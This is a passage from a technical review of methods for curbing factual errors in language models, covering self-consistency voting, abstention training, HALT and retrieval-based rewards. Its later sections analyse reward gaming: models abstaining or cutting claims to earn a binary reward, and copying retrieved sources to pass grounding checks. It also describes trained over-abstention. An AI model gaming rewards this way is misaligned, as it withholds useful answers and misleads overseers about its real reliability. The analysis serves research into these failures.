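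*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found a similarly wide range for the same model family, with accuracy between 42% and 83% at high agreement. An operator therefore can't infer from agreement alone how likely an answer is to be right, and needs to measure that likelihood on questions like those users will ask.

On questions that a model finds easy, abstaining whenever samples disagree can discard mostly correct answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) drew five samples from GPT-5 for each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The majority vote was wrong on about 10 questions, and on missed questions the samples typically all chose the same wrong option. The samples disagreed on about 75 questions. Abstaining on all of these would have removed at most 10 wrong answers and at least 65 correct ones, which is worthwhile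 only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 6.5 times the credit for a correct one. Voting was a better use of the samples here because it corrected 18 wrong first answers and didn't make any correct ones wrong.

### Checking with a second model

If one model repeats an error, another may not. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They therefore built a *cross-model probe*, which gives the first model's answer to a second model and takes a weighted average of the scores from two probes, one trained on each model's internal activations.

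Combining the model's own probe with a probe on a second model raised average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different ones. It also helped with inconsistent errors. The second model didn't have to be larger. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on self-consistent errors. A probe on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 0.81 alone, and the two together reached 0.85. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the combination reached 0.88.

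To do this, an operator needs access to both models' activations and labelled examples for training the probes. Tan and colleagues trained the probes on sets in which every wrong answer was of the type being tested. A real system would face both types, in unknown proportions.

The low overlap between models may also not hold everywhere. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options on GPQA-Diamond more often than expected by chance, at least for the two smaller sizes of each. GPQA is multiple-choice, whereas Tan and colleagues' experiments used open-ended answers. A second model is probably more useful for open-ended questions, where its errors have more room to differ from the first model's.

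Combining several signals from one model takes less computation. Ding ranked gpt-4.1-mini's answers to 50 GPQA questions by agreement, stated confidence and P(True), then averaged the rankings. Average selective risk across all levels of coverage was 0.37, compared with 0.44 for agreement alone, but the sample is too small to establish an improvement.

### Sampling from a model that already abstains

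Abstention training and checking sampled answers for disagreement might catch different errors or mostly the same ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a filter based on disagreement, treating the two as alternatives. Kalai and colleagues' case study comes closer to combining them, because Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions before the consistency check. The check removed about a third of Claude's wrong answers, compared with about two thirds for each of the other three models, which rarely abstained on their own.

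The scores with a stated penalty show a similar overlap within the same model. Without the penalty in the prompt, the check raised GPT-5's score by 23 points and Grok 4's by 19. With it, both models were already more cautious, and the check added only 12 and 4 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check added 9 points with or without the penalty. A cautious model may already decline many of the questions on which its samples would disagree, so a larger share of its remaining errors would be repeated across samples, and the check can't detect those. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of abstention training, since the models differ in many other ways and stating a penalty in the prompt is not the same as training.

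Sampling still lowered selective risk for every model, including Claude. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, majority voting had a similar effect on GPT-5-mini, which also often declines to answer.

The share of samples that are abstentions could also serve as a confidence signal. Yang and colleagues trained one model on a separate example for each sample, and it should decline a question about as often as it used to get it wrong. An operator could roughly estimate that share from ten samples and set a cut-off on it.

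## Long answers with many claims

If a biography contains thirty claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being true, the chance that all thirty are true is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. At an error penalty of 1, the threshold for answering is 50%, so a system that judged the biography as a single answer would withhold it. On average, it would discard 29 true claims to avoid one false one. For 95% of such biographies to be free of errors, the model would have to be right on 99.8% of its claims.

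Plain majority voting doesn't carry over either, because two sampled biographies almost never match word for word, even if they state the same facts.

*Partial abstention* means withholding or marking only the doubtful parts of an answer. Chow's rule then applies to each claim separately. At a penalty of 3, the model should state a claim that has a 97% chance of being true and withhold or mark one that has a 60% chance.

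Declining whole answers can be costly, as Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, found on five sets of long-form questions. They used an *F1 score*, which combines the share of claims that web evidence supports, P, with the number of supported claims relative to an expected number, R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Whole-answer abstention cut Qwen3-8B's average score from 65.6 to 30.2 out of 100. The measure penalises abstention by giving zero to any answer with no supported claims, but the drop still suggests that the model withheld a lot of correct material.

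Rewards designed for short answers can also fail on long ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods. Two of these, KnowRL and FAITH, reward short answers that match a reference. When asked for long answers, the KnowRL model became long-winded and imprecise, and the FAITH model gave one-word replies.

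### HALT

Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, apply the idea of known and unknown questions to the parts of an answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Have the pretrained model answer each training question, after showing it four examples.
2. Split the response into fragments, such as single statements, steps of a solution or lines of code.
3. Have a larger model grade the fragments against a reference, such as the person's Wikipedia article.
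4. Build a target response from the correct fragments, and fine-tune the model on it.

The fragments of a biography are treated as independent, so the target leaves out only the false ones. In mathematics, medicine and programming, later fragments can depend on earlier ones, so the target stops before the first error and ends with "Unsure from here".

The developer controls how cautious the model becomes by sampling several responses per question, ranking them by correctness, and choosing which one to build the target from. A lower-ranked response teaches more caution. For a biography of Saint Daniel the Stylite, the most cautious target contained only his date of death, while the least cautious contained four facts. In another question, the model had to find the fraction of a rectangle covered by a triangle with the same base and height. The most cautious target stopped after the triangle's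 area, the middle one added the rectangle's area, and the least cautious reached the answer, 1/2.

Franzmeyer and colleagues measured *correctness*, the share of fragments in an answer that are right, and *completeness*, the number of right fragments relative to the number a full answer needs. They trained one Llama 3 70B model on all four subjects at the most cautious setting. Its correctness was 87%, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its completeness was 25%, about 53% of the level after ordinary fine-tuning.

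These averages imply that, on a question that needs ten fragments, ordinary fine-tuning gives about 4.7 right and 4.5 wrong, while HALT gives 2.5 right and 0.4 wrong. HALT therefore scores better if a wrong fragment loses more than about half as much as a right one gains. But scoring by fragment is generous in mathematics and programming, because two correct lines of working count as 100% correct even if the solution never reaches an answer.

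HALT's advantage also depends on how completeness is defined. HALT had the highest F1 score in only 7 of 16 combinations of model and subject when completeness was measured against a full answer, but in 13 when it was measured against what the pretrained model could already get right.

Choosing fragments, rather than trimming them at random, helped in mathematics but not on medical questions. For Llama 3 8B, HALT scored 0.35 in both mathematics and programming, while whole-answer refusals, trained with Cheng and colleagues' method, scored 0.12 and 0.05 respectively. Randomly trimming fragments from the end to match the length of HALT's responses scored 0.08 in mathematics. On medical questions, random trimming scored 0.70 and HALT 0.68.

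In another version of HALT, the model keeps its doubtful fragments but labels them "Uncertain", much as steps were flagged in Wu, Liu and colleagues' experiment. Completeness stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and the unlabelled fragments were about as reliable as HALT's usual output. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not try this on biographies, where a model could add any number of labelled guesses. Both versions need a separate model for each level of caution.

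### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

Reinforcement learning can reduce false claims without target responses. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. For each training question, they save up to ten web pages in advance. When the model responds, the software retrieves the eight most relevant passages from these pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole response. The reward is 1 if this verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. A false claim therefore passes if no retrieved passage contradicts it, although the paper's abstract describes the reward as requiring an entirely correct output.

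In tests on biographies and on questions about other people, places and things, training reduced Qwen3-8B's average share of false claims from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 39.3%. Training with a reward based on the share of supported claims reduced it only to 40.6%.

The model learned to abstain on short questions. The table shows results for PopQA and GPQA before and after training, partly calculated from the published error and accuracy rates.

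| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8% → 55.2% | 78% → 60% |
| GPQA | 49% → 44% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1% → 27.5% | 51% → 39% |

Training removed about 18 wrong answers for every correct one lost on PopQA, and about five on GPQA. But with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the trained model would still score below zero on PopQA, so always abstaining would do better. When told to guess, the trained model was as accurate as before on both datasets, so it had not forgotten the answers.

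The model abstains this way because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. To maximise the reward alone, the model should abstain unless it is certain, as it would if errors carried an infinite penalty. The KL penalty works against complete refusal, and so does the fact that a group of eight responses provides no training signal if all of them are either correct or abstentions.

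Average performance on ten tests of other skills (knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions) hardly changed, going from 61.6 to 62.2 for Qwen3-8B and from 58.7 to 58.2 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended answers, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with the reward based on the share of supported claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of the ten tests dropped by more than 10%, so these results also depend on that monitoring.

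Luo and colleagues tested the binary reward themselves and found smaller benefits for Qwen models. Qwen3-8B's F1 score rose only from 65.6 to 65.8 and Qwen3-4B's fell from 60.6 to 59.7, though Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 61.5 to 68.1. F1 also depends on how many supported claims an answer contains, so it isn't directly comparable with a hallucination rate. But a model that mainly dropped false claims should still have had a higher F1 score.

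Their own method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer based on the reliable steps. To make the training data, they checked the claims in each step against web evidence and had GPT-5 rewrite the answers accordingly. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1, and further training with a stronger model as teacher raised it to 70.6.

### Earning the reward by saying less

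Under the binary reward, a text with one true claim gets the same reward as a text with thirty true claims, and the verifier is instructed not to count omissions as errors. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of being true, a text with thirty claims gets the reward 40% of the time, one with ten claims 74% of the time, and one with five 86% of the time.

The KL penalty limits this incentive without removing it. In theory, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

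p₀ × exp(r/β)

where p₀ is its probability under the starting model, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty. With a β of 0.001, a reward of 1 multiplies the probability by e¹⁰⁰⁰, which effectively eliminates every response that earns 0 and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose the starting model writes thirty claims half the time and ten claims the other half. Once the flawed texts are gone, short ones make up 74/(74 + 40), or 65%, of the rest. Actual training won't reach this optimum, but it should push the model in the same direction.

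Biographies written by Chen, Asai and colleagues' model went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims it dropped were therefore false. Its answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter without losing more comparisons.

This good result depended on the KL penalty. In a separate test, a β of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. But the main experiment with Qwen3-8B used 0.001, so the safe value apparently varies between models.

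Rewarding detail is another possible remedy. FactGRPO, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues retested, includes the term S/(1 + T) in its reward, where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. If every claim is supported, the term is 0.5 for one claim, 0.91 for ten and 0.97 for thirty. But supported claims that are irrelevant to the question also count, and 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained some. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps an all-or-nothing reward for factual accuracy and adds a penalty based on information density.

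### Choosing the most consistent sample

Voting can be adapted to free text by choosing the response that agrees best with the others. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced *universal self-consistency*, which puts all the samples in one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. In one example, the samples were lists of names and no two lists matched. The model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

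With eight samples, this method raised the share of truthful answers from Google's PaLM 2-L on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 62.1% to 67.7%. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for a plain vote and 85.7% for a single answer at a temperature of zero. Accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16 samples, perhaps because the model had trouble comparing so many long responses.

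The method also improved summaries, but asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one improved them further. On government reports, a measure of word overlap with expert summaries was 38.8 for a single summary, 40.2 for the most consistent and 42.4 for the most detailed.

*Latent self-consistency* compares responses without another prompt. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, append six special tokens to each response and use the model's activations at those tokens as a numerical summary. They trained only these tokens, so that responses with the same answer would have similar summaries. If S(i, j) is the similarity between responses i and j, the method returns the response i with the highest average of

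exp(S(i, j)/0.5)

over all the other responses j. The exponential favours responses that have close matches. Suppose response A has similarities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1 to the other three, while B has 0.6 to each. B has the higher average similarity (0.60 compared with 0.55), but A has the higher score (3.7 compared with 3.3).

The table shows average results, with ten samples per question, on six short-answer question sets and on long-answer tasks, including open questions, programs and summaries.

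| | Short: single | Short: plain vote | Short: universal | Short: latent | Long: universal | Long: latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 64.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

Latent self-consistency roughly matched plain voting on short answers and was slightly better than the universal version on long ones. It added less than 1% to sampling time, compared with 7–18% for the universal version. The gains over a single long response were modest. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, the share of truthful answers rose by 3.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.3 for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 for Llama 3.3 70B.

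### Checking each claim against the other samples

A method that picks one whole response from several samples keeps any false claims in that response. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) instead splits every sample into sentences, groups those that make the same point, and merges the ones that are consistent across samples into a new answer.

Suppose ten sampled biographies draw on 20 true claims, each with a 70% chance of appearing in any one sample, and 10 false claims, each with a 20% chance. Keeping only claims in at least five samples would retain about 19 of the true claims and 0.3 of the false ones on average. If three of the false claims were instead misconceptions with a 90% chance of appearing, all three would almost certainly be kept. A true but obscure fact with a 20% chance of appearing would usually be lost, because a simple count does not distinguish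 omitting a fact from contradicting it.

*EdgeJury* (2026) checks each claim in a final answer against candidate answers from several models, and treats claims the candidates omit differently from claims they contradict. It labels a claim "contradicted" if any candidate contradicts it, "consistent" if at least three support it and none contradicts it, and "uncertain" otherwise. The labels warn the user but don't change the answer.

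As with short answers, none of these methods can catch a false claim that every sample repeats. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes this limit for universal self-consistency. In Oh and Lee's tests of Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, answers that many samples shared were often false. Latent self-consistency picked a response from the largest group of matching answers 94% of the time, but only 48.8% of its picks were truthful. Universal self-consistency picked from the largest group less often (86.5%), yet 50.6% of its picks were truthful.

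### What automatic grading can miss

Long answers contain too many claims for people to check during training, so these methods use other models as graders. The grader in the HALT experiments mislabelled an average of 0.27 of 9.6 fragments per biography, but 1.14 of 7.9 (about 15%) in programming. Errors of that size make the 87% correctness figure less certain, since the same grader produced it.

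A grader that checks for contradictions can miss invented details that no retrieved page mentions. Chen, Asai and colleagues found their training pages by searching with a reference response, so the pages may not cover other claims a model makes up. But the model also improved on their biography test, which counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it, so it is unlikely to have mainly learned to invent claims that couldn't be checked. Requiring support, however, counts a true claim as false when the search finds no evidence for it.

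A verifier's false alarms also favour short answers. If a verifier had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, an answer with thirty true claims would lose its reward 26% of the time, compared with 5% for an answer with five. Rewarding agreement with retrieved sources creates another shortcut, since a model can copy them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that common defences against copying only shifted the problem.

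Graders may also give credit for true claims that don't answer the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. They retested five methods, not including HALT or the binary reward, and none significantly outperformed the original model overall. Some reproductions were incomplete, and FactGRPO received only a tenth of its published training. But using a different evidence source, expected number of claims or grading model changed the scores more than any training method did.
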